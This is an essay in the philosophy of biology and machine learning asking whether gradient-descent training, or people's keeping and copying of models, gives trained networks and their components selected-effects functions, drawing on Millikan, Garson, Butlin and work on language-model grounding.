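# Evolutionary functions for machine learning systems: whether training and selection give a model a purpose

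## What functions are and how a model is trained

A thing's function is what it is for, as opposed to whatever else it happens to do. Hearts are for pumping blood and can openers are for opening cans. Such claims do more than describe behaviour, since a heart that has stopped pumping is still for pumping and has failed at it. Philosophers have argued for decades over what makes such claims true. One influential answer is that a heart is for pumping because natural selection preserved past hearts for their pumping. A thing's selected-effects function, also known as its etiological function, is an effect that past instances of it had and that helps explain why it exists or persists now.

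Machine learning raises the question again for artefacts that nobody designed in detail. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights, so no engineer picks them. Yet people who study trained models often say that a unit (one small calculating element) inside an image-recognition model "is for" detecting edges, or that a chatbot "malfunctioned" when it gave a dangerous answer. Such talk of purpose is easy to justify for a can opener, because somebody shaped the cutting wheel to cut. But the developers of the image model wanted a program that could name what is in a photograph, and they may never have thought about edges. If the unit really is for detecting edges, something other than a plan for that unit makes it so. Otherwise, the phrase is only a loose way of saying that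 the unit responds to edges.

An artefact's selected-effects function may rest on the model's own past, either on what the unit did during training or on what earlier models did that led people to keep and copy them. A selected-effects function with this basis is an evolutionary function. The artefact may be a whole model or a component of one, from a single weight to a circuit, which is a group of units that work together.

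### Function, effect and the mathematical sense

In mathematics, a function is a rule that assigns one output to each input. Every model computes a function in this sense, such as one from pixels to labels. Even an untrained model with random weights does, though its labels are nonsense. We therefore can't infer anything about a model's purpose from the fact that it computes a mathematical function.

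A function is also narrower than an effect. The heart's function is to pump blood, and its thumping noise is a side effect, even though the noise is useful to a doctor with a stethoscope. Warming the chip is likewise a side effect of running a model. The philosopher Garson says that functions in the full sense differ from side effects, and that a thing with such a function can malfunction. He uses these two marks to separate the full sense from a minimal one, common in the life sciences, in which "function" means little more than an activity that a structure makes possible. In the minimal sense, a crushed kneecap that no longer lets the knee extend is an altered bone that permits different activities, so it is not malfunctioning. Garson complains that biologists switch between the two senses without notice. The same switch is easy to make with "this unit detects edges", which can mean that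 the unit responds to edges or that it is supposed to detect them.

### Selected effects

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 an account of function that became the starting point for much of the later debate. In the version of 1976, which Godfrey-Smith quotes, the function of X is Z when two things hold:

- X is there because it does Z;
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Godfrey-Smith admires the schema's brevity, joking that definitions of function in the 1960s ran to at least six lines and four variables. The schema also correctly identifies pumping as the heart's function, since hearts are there because they pump, and pumping results from their being there. Thumping doesn't qualify because, although it also results from hearts being there, it isn't why they are there.

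The word "because" needs explaining, though. An effect comes after its cause, so what X does now cannot explain why X is there. Garson's example is zebra stripes, which on the leading theory deter biting flies. The flies that a zebra's stripes keep off today cannot have caused those stripes, but flies kept off in the past can have, because striped zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones and living zebras inherited their stripes from them. The explanation is partial, as Garson says, and accounts for the trait's presence in the population but not in every member. With "because" read this way, Wright's schema becomes the selected-effects theory. Wright himself denied that "X is there because it does Z" reduces to a statement about what things like X did in the past. For this reason Ruth Millikan, one of the theory's two main architects, insists that her analysis and Wright's do not overlap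 at all.

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a rough definition of "proper function", her term for function in the sense of purpose. A thing can have a proper function in two ways. First, A has the proper function F if it is a copy (or a copy of a copy) of earlier things that did F, partly because of the properties A copies from them, and if A exists because they did F. Hearts have their function in this way. Second, A can derive the proper function F from the device that made it, if that device had the function of getting F done and normally does so by making things like A. This second way matters for artefacts. Millikan holds that intentions have proper functions that match their contents, so a can opener built on an entirely new principle can take its function from its inventor's intention, though it has no ancestors, and even if it never opens a can.

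Karen Neander, the other architect, stayed closer to biology. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander 1991) defines a trait's proper function as the effect for which natural selection selected it. In her full definition, which Buller quotes, the function of an item in an organism is to do what items of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (roughly, their success in spreading their genes, including copies carried by relatives) and that caused selection of the genotype behind the item. A trained model has no genotype, so this definition cannot apply to it unaltered. Millikan's might, if something in training or in the copying of models amounts to reproduction. Garson and others have loosened the copying requirement to include learning, which brings neural networks much closer to qualifying.

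The selected-effects account is attractive mainly because it explains how a thing can have a function it cannot perform. A heart has the function of pumping because of its history, but whether it can pump depends on its present condition. Millikan thinks accounts based on present abilities fail to explain such cases. The fact that typical hearts pump does not explain why an atypical heart belongs to the same category. Typical members of a category do not always succeed either. A typical mating display, for example, may fail to attract a mate.

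Millikan tests her history-based definition of function with a thought experiment. Suppose that scattered molecules happen to come together into an exact double of you. On her definition, the double's heart is not for pumping, because it wasn't copied from anything and nothing with a function made it. She accepts this and compares the heart to fool's gold, since it has the marks of purpose without having a purpose. Similarly, a program that fills a model with random weights could, by extraordinary luck, produce the exact weights of a trained translation system. If functions come from history alone, that model is not for translating and none of its components is for anything, even though it would translate as well as the trained system.

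How worrying this is depends on what a definition of function is meant to achieve, and Millikan and Neander disagree about that. Millikan offers a theoretical definition, like "water is H₂O", which describes what functions are, whatever speakers have in mind. Neander argues that conceptual analysis has an important role in the philosophy of science, and defends the theory without giving up such analysis. The difference affects a standard objection, that William Harvey in the seventeenth century discovered what the heart is for without having heard of natural selection. Millikan replies that the objection has force only against an analysis of the concept. Engineers who call a unit an edge detector may likewise not be thinking of its history. If Millikan is right about the kind of definition needed, that history may still be what makes their description true.

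### Two rival families

For artefacts, the more traditional view derives functions from intentions: a thing is for whatever people designed it, or use it, to do. An AI system's deployment function is what people design, deploy or use it to do, and a component can have one derivatively, through what it contributes to the system's. The view is close to common sense, but Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *Technical Functions*, list questions it has to answer before it is a theory: which people count, whether any user can give a thing a new function or only the engineers who designed it, and which of their many wishes and beliefs matter. An example from Robert Cummins, whose own theory is of a different kind, shows that what people use a thing for need not explain why it is there. A slab from a collapsing building lands upright in a mosaic, and for centuries the local people tell the time by its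 shadow. Cummins allows that telling the time is the slab's function, because standard use can confer one. Yet the slab is there because a building fell down, not because it tells the time. So if Cummins is right that the slab has a function, Wright's schema gives the wrong answer for it. Cummins adds that even in a designed object, what helps to bring a part into place is at most the designer's belief that the part will work, and that belief can be false.

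The remaining family of accounts defines functions without appeal to intentions or the past. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, starts from a common kind of scientific explanation, which explains how a system does something complicated by describing the simpler things its parts can do and how those parts fit together. An assembly line can produce a car because each station can complete one task, and the tasks, done in the right order, produce a car. A worker's function on the line is whichever of their abilities figures in this explanation. In general, the function of x in a system s is to do F, relative to an analysis of some capacity of s, if x can do F in s and the analysis adequately explains the capacity partly by appeal to that ability. This is a causal-role function, and it is always relative to a capacity. For example, the heart functions as a pump relative to the circulatory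 system's capacity to move oxygen and food around the body. Cummins concedes that one could also analyse how the circulatory system produces its noises, with the heart as the source of the throb, but he argues that this analysis has little point because the parts do much the same sort of thing as the whole and their organisation explains almost nothing. He holds that the more the organisation explains, the more appropriate it is to speak of functions, and he admits that this is a matter of degree.

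Half a century ago, Cummins listed "complex computers" among the things whose real and intended functions may well diverge. His method suits a trained model because a researcher can apply it without knowing how the model came about. It has trouble with breakdown, because a thing must be able to perform a causal-role function in order to have it, and a diseased heart may be unable to pump. Millikan argues that Cummins has defined what it is to function *as* something, which is different from having a purpose. Clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle, but they have no purpose. If she is right, the causal-role and selected-effects theories need not conflict, as long as nobody treats a finding about what a component does now as a finding about what it is supposed to do.

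### Four tests for a theory of artefact functions

Houkes and Vermaas wanted a firmer basis for judging theories of function than reactions to odd cases, such as a Bible that happens to stop a bullet, so they began with four ordinary facts about artefacts. People use the same artefact in many ways, some more proper than others (a car can carry passengers or ram a shop front). Artefacts sometimes fail. Their physical make-up limits what they can do. And people invent new ones. Houkes and Vermaas turned each fact into a requirement that a theory must meet. The right-hand column below adds a case from machine learning.

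| Test | What a theory of functions must do | A case with a trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proper and accidental functions | Separate a limited number of lasting functions from passing ones | Someone uses a translation model to produce filler text for a page layout |
| Malfunction | Allow a thing to have a proper function that it fails to perform | A spam filter lets a fraudulent message through |
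| Support | Require some grounds for ascribing the function, even if the thing is broken or has the function only briefly | A firm calls its chatbot a diagnostician with no evidence that it can diagnose |
| Innovation | Ascribe the intuitively correct functions to new kinds of thing | A model is the first program of any kind to do a certain task |

None of the three families passes easily in its simple form. Intentional theories handle new inventions well, since an inventor can intend something unheard of, but they need an outside check, because a person can intend a thing to do something it cannot do. Causal-role theories have support built in but have trouble accounting for malfunction. Selected-effect theories allow for malfunction but have difficulty with the first thing of its kind, because it has no predecessors (Millikan's derived functions are one way round this). A later survey,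 *Theories of Technical Functions* (Houkes and Vermaas, 2023), describes the strengths and weaknesses of the three as complementary for technology. Houkes and Vermaas's own ICE theory puts intentions first and borrows from the other two.

The list is an imperfect standard. Houkes and Vermaas had tangible objects in mind, from tea bags to microchips, and a model is a set of numbers that many machines can hold at once. They were also thinking of whole artefacts that people handle, whereas the hard cases in machine learning are often components that no user sees. They say openly that their choice of requirements is to some extent arbitrary, and they invite critics to construct a different list and a theory to go with it. A defender of selected effects would probably do so, because the four requirements leave out the central idea of Wright's schema, that a function should help explain why the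 thing is there. Still, the requirements are modest, and anyone whose account of what a trained model is for fails one of them should explain why.

### How a model comes about

The three families appeal to different facts, and for a trained model most of those facts concern how people and programs produce it. Developers begin with an architecture, the fixed layout of the calculation. They decide how many layers it has, how many units go in each layer, and which results feed into which. In the models behind chatbots, the layout includes attention heads, parts that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. Developers write the code for the architecture as they would other software, but the code doesn't specify the values of the weights, of which a large model has many billions.

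A program then gives every weight a random value, a step called random initialisation. This is done so that the units in a layer can come to do different things. If they started out identical, training would change them all in the same way and they would stay identical. Which unit ends up responding to which kind of edge depends partly on these starting values.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to each possible next fragment of text), the usual loss on one prediction is

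loss = −ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If *p* was 0.1 the loss is about 2.3; if *p* was 0.5 it is about 0.7; and a model that was certain and correct would have a loss of zero.

Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. For every weight, the training program works out how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone moved a little. That rate is the gradient for the weight. The program then moves all the weights at once, each against its own gradient:

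new weight = old weight − step size × gradient.

A toy model with a single weight *w* shows the arithmetic. Its output is *w* times the input, the input is 2, the right output is 6, and the loss is the square of the error. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The gradient is −16, so with a step size of 0.05 the weight rises to 1.8 and the loss drops to 5.76. After one more step *w* is 2.28 and the loss is about 2.1. The weight is approaching 3, where the loss is zero, although the program was given only the right output and not the weight that produces it. In a real model the gradient for each weight depends on the current values of the others, and the program recomputes it at each step on a new small batch of data. In the standard procedure, the program repeatedly revises a single set of weights.

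For a language model, the longest stage is usually pretraining, in which the program runs this procedure on an enormous body of text to train the model to predict the next word. The resulting model can continue almost any document but is a poor assistant, so the next stage is fine-tuning. One fine-tuning method keeps the same kind of loss but uses a smaller collection of examples, such as questions with good answers that people have written. Another method uses reward. The model produces answers, people or an automatic scorer grade them, and the program changes the weights to make highly graded answers more probable. The graders score only the answers, so they don't need to know what is going on inside the model.

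During training, the program saves copies of the weights at intervals. Developers often also train several variants with different data or settings. They compare the saved versions on tests not used in training, choose one, and drop the rest. After release, the developer or its customers run copies of the chosen model on many machines. Where the weights are available, other people fine-tune them for their own purposes. Eventually, the developer withdraws the model and replaces it with a successor. Selection after training consists of choosing, copying, adapting and retiring finished models in this way.

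A trained model therefore has two histories that could supply the "because" in Wright's schema. A weight has its present value partly because of how changes to it affected the loss at thousands of earlier steps. The model as a whole is in use partly because people preferred it to other versions. These histories can give different functions, since the training loss and people's reasons for choosing a model are seldom the same.

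## The view that training gives models functions

Several philosophers argue that training alone is enough to give a model's components functions. They point out that an animal can acquire a habit during its life that none of its ancestors had, so natural selection cannot have favoured that habit. If the habit still has a function, learning must be able to confer functions, and machine learning may be one kind of learning that does so.

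### From natural selection to learning

Fred Dretske, an American philosopher of mind, gave an influential account of what learning does in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates it with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at a few and likes the taste, and a connection forms between that state and pecking. The connection forms partly because the state occurs when red pellets are present. If it had occurred with gravel instead, pecking would not have been rewarded. According to Dretske, the state only carried information about red pellets before the bird learned, but now the bird uses it as an indicator of them, and it represents them.

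In Butlin's statement of the theory, an output of type B counts as an action when three conditions hold:

- internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment;
- the system learns to produce B when it is in an R state;
- it learns this partly because R states correlate with E.

The last condition resembles Wright's schema because it concerns why the connection is there. If a stray growth of nerve fibres connected the same visual state to pecking, the bird would peck at red pellets without having learned to do so because of what the state indicates.

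Dretske wanted a theory of action, and he required learning because thermostats would otherwise count as acting. So would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why evolution or design could not set up the connection just as well. His objection is awkward for a theory of action, but a theory of functions can accept it, because such a theory needs only the weaker claim that learning is one way a thing can acquire a function.

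Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, gives a general argument for the weaker claim. He says the best reason to accept the selected-effects theory is that it separates functions from lucky accidents, lets a function explain why a trait exists, and allows for malfunction. Appealing to trial-and-error learning does all of this too. Suppose an animal tries running, jumping and pulling a lever, and only pulling the lever produces food. The animal comes to pull the lever more often, and "because pulling it brings food" correctly explains why, by referring to the effects of earlier pulls. Anyone who accepts for these reasons that natural selection confers functions should accept that learning does too. Garson stresses that the argument doesn't depend on how closely learning resembles natural selection.

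Garson then drops the requirement of copying. Millikan had already accepted trial-and-error learning as a source of functions, because she held that the animal copies one lever-pull from another. Garson suspects that the animal simply retains one disposition and loses others, and he finds a clearer case in synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. If experimenters cover one of a kitten's eyes from birth, then within months most cells in its visual cortex respond only to the open eye. Covering both eyes has no such effect, so disuse can't explain the change. The synapses that serve the open eye displace those that serve the covered one. A surviving synapse has no offspring, but it lasted because it carried visual information, and Garson concludes that carrying visual information is its function. On his generalised theory, a trait's function is whatever activity caused it to reproduce more,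 or to last longer, than alternatives in the same population.

Weights don't have offspring either. Standard training revises a single set of them, so a theory that requires copying hardly applies until training is over. Garson offers his theory for biological functions and says that a failure to cover artefacts would not count against it, so anyone who extends it to models has to defend the extension. But the parity argument has no premise about living tissue. The unit that responds to edges does so because, at earlier steps of training, responding to edges lowered the loss and the program kept or strengthened the weights responsible. Warming the chip played no part in this and is an accident. If a disk error corrupts one of the weights, the unit may stop responding to edges and so fail to perform its function. The history explains more here than it does for zebras' stripes, because the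 training run explains why this particular unit has its weights.

The same reasoning helps selected-effects theories with a hard case, the first artefact of its kind. The first translation network had no predecessors, but training revised its components over thousands of steps before anyone used it. By the end of training, the components had the history of selection that these theories require.

A philosopher who thinks functions require copying can still give learned structures functions. Millikan would say that the brain's general capacity to select synapses evolved to fit the animal to its surroundings, and that the resulting connections derive their functions from that capacity. Similarly, a model's weights would derive their functions from the training program, which engineers wrote to produce weights that lower the loss. Garson finds such indirect accounts needlessly complicated. If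 a component has its function only because the training program has one, and the program has its function only because engineers meant it to, then the purpose again comes from human intentions. On Garson's direct account, what the component itself did in training is enough to give it a function.

### Why persistence is not enough

An old counterexample shows that the theory can't count an effect as a function just because it helps a thing persist. Christopher Boorse, criticising Wright in 1976, described a leak in a gas hose that persists because the escaping gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it. The leak satisfies Wright's schema, since it is there because it releases gas, and gas escapes because the leak is there. But releasing gas isn't the leak's function, and a leak that clogs with dirt has not malfunctioned. Similarly, a software bug that happens to disable the error log may survive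 for years because nobody sees a report of it, but hiding itself is not the bug's function.

Garson's restriction to populations excludes the leak because a single hole in a single hose doesn't outlast other holes by competing or cooperating with them. Nicholas Shea, whose 2018 theory of representation Butlin draws on, excludes it by listing the processes that can give a feature a function, rather than looking for one general definition. These processes stabilise a feature because of its effects, and thereby give it the function of producing them. They include natural selection and learning from feedback, and the leak doesn't persist through either.

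Shea could be criticised for choosing the items on his list to get the answers he wanted. He replies that natural selection and learning are how nature builds and adjusts complex systems that bring about outcomes robustly, meaning in varied circumstances. Poisoning repairers does not build any such system. Butlin adds that learning, like natural selection, can produce complex adaptations that accumulate, and that every real form of learning is itself a product of natural selection or design and so has a function of its own.

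The case for functions from training is stronger in Shea's version than in Garson's, although Garson's is the more unified theory. Feedback on outputs determines which features of a system persist through training, so Shea's condition is easy to meet if artificial learning counts. Garson's is harder to meet because it is disputable whether the weights of one network form a population. He also denies that Hebb's rule (roughly, that a connection strengthens when one cell often activates another) creates new functions by itself, since it involves no competition.

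### AlexNet, DQN and the difference between functions and goals

Butlin compares two networks from the early years of deep learning. AlexNet, from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. It learned by gradient descent from correctly labeled images. In the trained network, some pattern of activity correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda". The pattern causes that output because it correlates with pandas, since training tended to preserve combinations of weights that linked the pattern to the correct label.

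AlexNet thus meets all three of Dretske's conditions, so his theory counts it as an agent. Butlin considers this a mistake in the theory, because AlexNet isn't pursuing anything. The result would also have surprised Dretske, who wrote in 1993 that nothing artificial could be a product of learning, although his own book had discussed learning in neural networks. The conditions fail as a test of agency, but they are still useful as a sign of function. On Butlin's account, when learning stabilises a feature, the feature's function is to do whatever caused learning to stabilise it. The panda pattern's function is to get pandas labelled as pandas, much as a heart's function is to pump blood even though a heart isn't an agent.

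DQN, which reached human-level scores on Atari video games in 2015, learned by reinforcement. It received the pixels on the screen and the score, and it chose joystick moves. Nobody told it the correct move. It learned estimates of how much reward would eventually follow from taking an action *a* in a state *s*, written Q(*s*, *a*), and after each move the program adjusted the estimate in the direction of an error:

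error = R + γQ(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*).

Here R is the reward just received, Q(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimate for the best action in the new state, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. A made-up game shows how credit for a reward passes back to an earlier move. Stepping right earns 1 point and ends the game. Stepping left earns nothing but leads to a room where opening a chest earns 10 points and ends the game. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate by half the error. The first time the system opens the chest, the error is 10 and the estimate for opening it rises to 5. The next time the system steps left, it still earns nothing, but the error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the estimate for stepping left rises to 2.25. The estimate for stepping right can never exceed 1, so the estimate for stepping left is higher from then on.

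This is what Butlin thinks AlexNet lacks. He proposes that an entity is an agent if and only if:

- it gives different outputs to different inputs, at least in some cases, because of a process in which learning plays a part;
- that process is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and that it functions to promote a particular kind of feedback over episodes of interaction.

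AlexNet meets the first condition but not the second. Its label for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next, and even if it did, the training procedure compares each label only with the right one. DQN meets both conditions. Butlin treats being an agent and having goals as equivalent, so DQN has goals as well as components with functions, while AlexNet has only the functions. A function is a standard for a feature, whereas a goal is a standard for what the whole system does over a period of time. Butlin uses "goal" as a technical term and doesn't mean that DQN has an aim in mind.

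Engineers often train a system until it is good enough and then run it with its weights fixed. Butlin prefers to judge whether a system is an agent by how its outputs came about. On this approach, DQN is still an agent after its weights are frozen, because it still moves as it does as a result of past learning. It became an agent gradually, as learning came to explain more of its behaviour. A model likewise keeps the functions it got from training, because that training still explains what it does. Butlin is also somewhat attracted to the view that being an agent means having the capacity to learn in the right way. On that view, freezing the weights would end DQN's agency, and the untrained network, pressing buttons at random, would already be an agent.

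Suppose someone records which moves a trained DQN makes on which screens, then uses supervised learning to train a second network to make the same moves. Butlin says this mimic is not an agent, however exactly it plays. The DQN learned its moves from their effect on the score, but the mimic's own training never responded to the score. On his account, the mimic's components still have functions, though different ones. If the DQN habitually walked into a trap, a component of the mimic that reproduces this habit is doing what training kept it for, even though the move loses points.

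Many readers will find it strange that two systems that play identically should differ in this way. Butlin replies that accounts based on what happens just before an output have trouble separating DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning at that moment. This reply works only for someone who already thinks DQN and AlexNet differ in kind, and a critic could say that they differ only in the tasks they perform. His distinction between functions and goals is therefore less well supported than the claim that both networks have components with functions, which needs only the first half of his account. Butlin goes further in a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), arguing that reinforcement learners that use a model of their environment to search ahead can act for reasons.

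### Language models: functions about text or about the world

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) apply the idea to language models in a very general form, saying that the function of a weight configuration depends on its role in minimising the loss during training. They base this on teleosemantics, a family of theories on which what an internal state represents depends on the function of that state or of the mechanism that produces it. They acknowledge that mutations are random whereas training moves weights towards lower loss, but reply that both processes supply a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. Not everyone accepts this reply.

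The formula is too coarse as it stands. Every organ that natural selection preserved helped ancestors to survive and reproduce, but that doesn't distinguish what a heart is for from what a liver is for. Similarly, one has to say *how* a configuration of weights lowered the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example suggests an answer for one small model, Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues built in 2022. It learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no rules and no picture of the board. The researchers then trained probes, small separate classifiers that used the model's internal activity to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers edited the activity to correspond to a different board, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. The model also played equally well after an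 opening move that they had left out of its training data, which is hard to explain if it had memorised games.

Training presumably kept the weights that track the board because tracking the board helped to predict legal moves. The experiments show directly what the states do in the finished model, but the explanation of why training kept those weights is an inference. It is a good inference here, because there are far too many positions to memorise and a record of the board is an obvious help.

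A sceptic can accept all this and still say that the components of a language model have functions that concern only text. In Othello, the sequence of moves fixes the position, and Goldstein and Levinstein concede that the game's rules are rather like a grammar. Sentences about dogs and rainstorms don't fix the facts in this way, because they can be false. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) took up this question in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, drawing on an old puzzle of Stevan Harnad's. Someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, and finds only meaningless symbols defined by other meaningless symbols. Language models work with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols, but one can likewise ask whether any of their internal states are about things outside the text.

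The published version of the paper draws two conditions from teleosemantic theories, and Coelho Mollo and Millière explain in a 2026 account of it how a language model could meet them. First, an internal state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long causal chain. For example, people wrote about dogs in the training text because there are dogs. Much of what anyone knows about quarks also came indirectly, through books. Second, evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system to persist or reproduce.

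Their main route to the second condition is fine-tuning, particularly for factual accuracy. Many texts claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. In pretraining, the right next word is whichever word the writer used, so a component that follows the popular error can lower the loss as much as one that follows the facts, and on some pages more. But if graders in fine-tuning mark the false answer down, an internal state that helps the model answer correctly persists because of the information it carries about the world. Its function then concerns the Great Wall as well as sentences about it. This argument depends on the grading, because graders who reward whatever sounds right to them may select for something else.

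Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that predicting text may sometimes be enough without fine-tuning. They find this most plausible in formally constrained domains such as board games, where a state that tracks the position helps predict the next move. Goldstein and Levinstein go further, arguing that some internal understanding of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook, so next-word prediction can itself select for the ability to track the world. They may well be right about subjects where texts are mostly accurate. But where texts are full of common errors, prediction rewards tracking what people write rather than what is true, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's caution seems better justified.

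On their view, cameras and robot bodies do less to connect a model to the world than one might expect. A language model attached to a robot to turn spoken orders into low-level commands gains no new connection to the world just because another part of the machine moves. Training does make a difference when it ties perception and movement to success, as it does in recent models for controlling robots. Some internal states then persist because they help the robot act successfully.

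Successive stages of training can also give one component conflicting functions. Pretraining may have kept it because it continued a familiar falsehood, and fine-tuning may then have adapted it to answer truthfully. Harriet Fagerberg has criticised Garson's theory for allowing such conflicts. Garson accepts them as an interesting consequence of the theory. He says the brain's reward system may have evolved to pursue food and sex and then acquired, through an individual's experience, the function of pursuing cocaine. He adds that the traditional version has conflicts too, because natural selection can act on groups and individuals in opposite directions.

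Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, asks what separates a language model from an ordinary industrial controller whose settings an engineer has tuned until it works. In both cases a human judges success. A defender can answer that the judge's role is limited. Graders mark answers without knowing what is inside the model, and the state that persists does so because of what it contributed, whether or not anyone planned it. If repeated trials tuned the controller in the same way, its settings may have functions too, which a theory that doesn't claim to find minds can accept. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects more broadly that every attempt to specify grounding turns it into another description in language, when grounding itself, if it is real, is not a linguistic relation. But a description of something non-linguistic, such as digestion,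 can still be true.

### Reinforcement learning since 2022

Butlin's verdict on language models needs updating. He wrote in 2022 that models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because in training their predictions don't affect what text they receive next. When such a model later generates text, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but it wasn't trained to exploit this. Butlin mentioned reinforcement learning as an extra that developers sometimes added, as OpenAI had done with InstructGPT.

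Developers of leading chatbots still begin training with next-word prediction, but they now routinely follow it with reinforcement learning. This stage uses ratings of the model's answers, mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check, and longer tasks in which the model issues commands and reads the results. Coelho Mollo and Millière, writing in 2026, say that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what these models can do.

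The longer tasks fit Butlin's conditions well, since each command changes what the model reads next and the reward depends on how the episode turns out. Single rated answers are a less clear case. If each word is an output, the model acts in sequence and receives its reward at the end. But Butlin treats the whole sentence as the output of a translation program that compares candidate sentences before committing to one. If a chatbot's whole answer is also a single output, then rating it resembles a multi-armed bandit problem, where a system learns which of several levers gives the most reward and its choices don't alter the situation it faces next. Butlin says that systems for solving such problems are not generally agents. So on his account, the components of a chatbot that learned only from ratings of single answers have functions, but whether the chatbot has goals depends on what one counts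 as an output.

### A model that nobody trained

If functions come from training, then a weight file that matches a trained one only by luck has no functions, just as Millikan's molecular double has none. The case is useful as a test of the definition, although chance would never produce such a file in practice. A small model with a billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 billion bits, and the odds of getting them all right by tossing coins are one in two to the power of 16 billion.

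The objection is that the verdict is absurd, because the lucky file and the trained one contain the same units doing the same work, and no examination of the files could show which one has components with functions. *Selection is Inescapable (Part 1)*, a post defending the selected-effects theory, reports a related objection by Dong and Piccinini, who say that new mutations and new artefacts are "clearly functional" even though nothing has selected them.

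Butlin accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human that emerged by chance from a swamp would not immediately be an agent, and he cites Millikan and Shea in support. Garson makes the position sound less odd by comparing functions with other historical properties, such as being a sibling or an igneous rock. A stranger who looked exactly like someone's sister would not be that person's sister, and a physical examination of the stranger alone might not reveal this.

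The two files also differ in what can be explained about them. The unit in the trained file responds to edges because of how doing so affected the loss, while the unit in the lucky file does so only by chance. Someone who wants functions to explain why things are there has good reason to treat the files differently, but someone who only wants to know how the file translates can describe the unit's causal role in the same words for both. *Selection is Inescapable (Part 2)* allows for this second kind of description. It concludes that an account of functions can't do without past selection, but acknowledges that scientists often use "function" to mean simply an activity or an effect.

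When a firm puts a trained model on a thousand machines, none of the copies has been through training, but each has its weights because someone copied them from a file that had. Millikan's definition allows functions to pass down through copying, so the case for these copies having functions is stronger than the case for the lucky file. But if people found the lucky file, noticed that it translated well, and kept and copied it for that reason, its descendants could acquire the function of translating without any training.

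## The view that functions come from which models are kept and copied

If people can give a lucky file a function by keeping and copying it for what it does, they can do the same for a file that came out of training. On this second evolutionary view, selection acts on whole models after training. A translation model is for translating because earlier copies of it translated well and people went on running and copying it for that reason. (Whether anything like selection also happens among the weights within one training run is a separate dispute.)

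### Reproductively established families

Millikan calls a group of things linked by copying a reproductively established family. In her theory, a thing has a function only if it belongs to such a family and some process of selection has acted on that family. Roloff, a philosopher who works on the theory, explains that these requirements exclude cases like the water cycle. If a thing had a function whenever the effects of earlier stages helped to bring about the present one, the stages of the water cycle would have functions, since last year's rain helped to make this year's clouds.

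Copying is a fairly loose relation here. Roughly, B copies A in some respect if B resembles A in that respect and would have been different if A had been. Nobody has to intend the copy, and it needn't resemble the original in every way. Godfrey-Smith finds two similar elements in how biologists talk about replication, a resemblance and a suitable causal link.

Weight files easily meet this standard. When a firm loads a model onto a new server, every number in the copy matches the master file, and a different master file would have produced a different copy. A fine-tuned model is a less exact copy, but it has many of its abilities because the original had them, and for those abilities it belongs to the same family as the original. Anything it learned only in fine-tuning has not yet been copied.

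A model can also inherit its architecture without inheriting any weights, as when an engineer reads a paper and writes code with the same layout. Attention heads, as a kind of part, can therefore have a function because earlier models with attention heads did well. But we can learn little from this about what a particular head in a particular model is for.

This view is harder to apply to a training recipe (the architecture, data, loss and settings). If a developer runs one recipe twice from different random values, the second model isn't a copy of the first, because altering the first would have changed nothing in the second. But hearts aren't copies of other hearts either, since parents pass on genes and the genes build a new heart. Millikan allows for this with higher-order families, whose members are produced by copied devices that have the function of producing them. Two models from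 one recipe could be related in this way. Since the recipe doesn't determine which unit does which job, this account can give a function to the model, and perhaps to kinds of component that appear in every run, but hardly to one numbered unit.

Models also inherit behaviour through training data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company fine-tunes its chat models on ideal responses written by humans or existing models. If the older model had written different responses, the new one would probably answer differently too, even if the two share no weights.

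Copying produces a family of things, but it is not enough to give them a function. In *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, Matthen describes Millikan's functions as referring to past circumstances in which copies of some things survived and copies of others did not. So to show that models have such functions, one must establish both that they form lineages and that what they do helps explain which lineages continue.

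### Evidence that models form lineages

Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, treat deep learning as an evolving population whose organisms are algorithms, as they appear in the papers and code published each year at conferences such as NeurIPS. The algorithms vary, authors reuse traits from earlier papers, and some traits spread while others disappear. In their illustration, ReLU, a simple formula for turning a unit's input into its output, spreads while tanh, an older formula, dies out.

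Kaznatcheev and Kording compare training to the development of an organism, which grows a working body from a written description, rather than to selection. Selection acts on the descriptions, and it favours tools that make development less fragile. In 2002, Kording had to derive his networks' gradients by hand, and a mismatch between these and the code for the loss could ruin the model. In 2022, Kaznatcheev wrote only the loss, and software computed the gradients. Kaznatcheev and Kording say that the benefit to each project helps explain why such tools evolved. The tools also sped up the field as a whole, but on a selected-effects theory that looks like a side effect, because it isn't why any one researcher adopted them.

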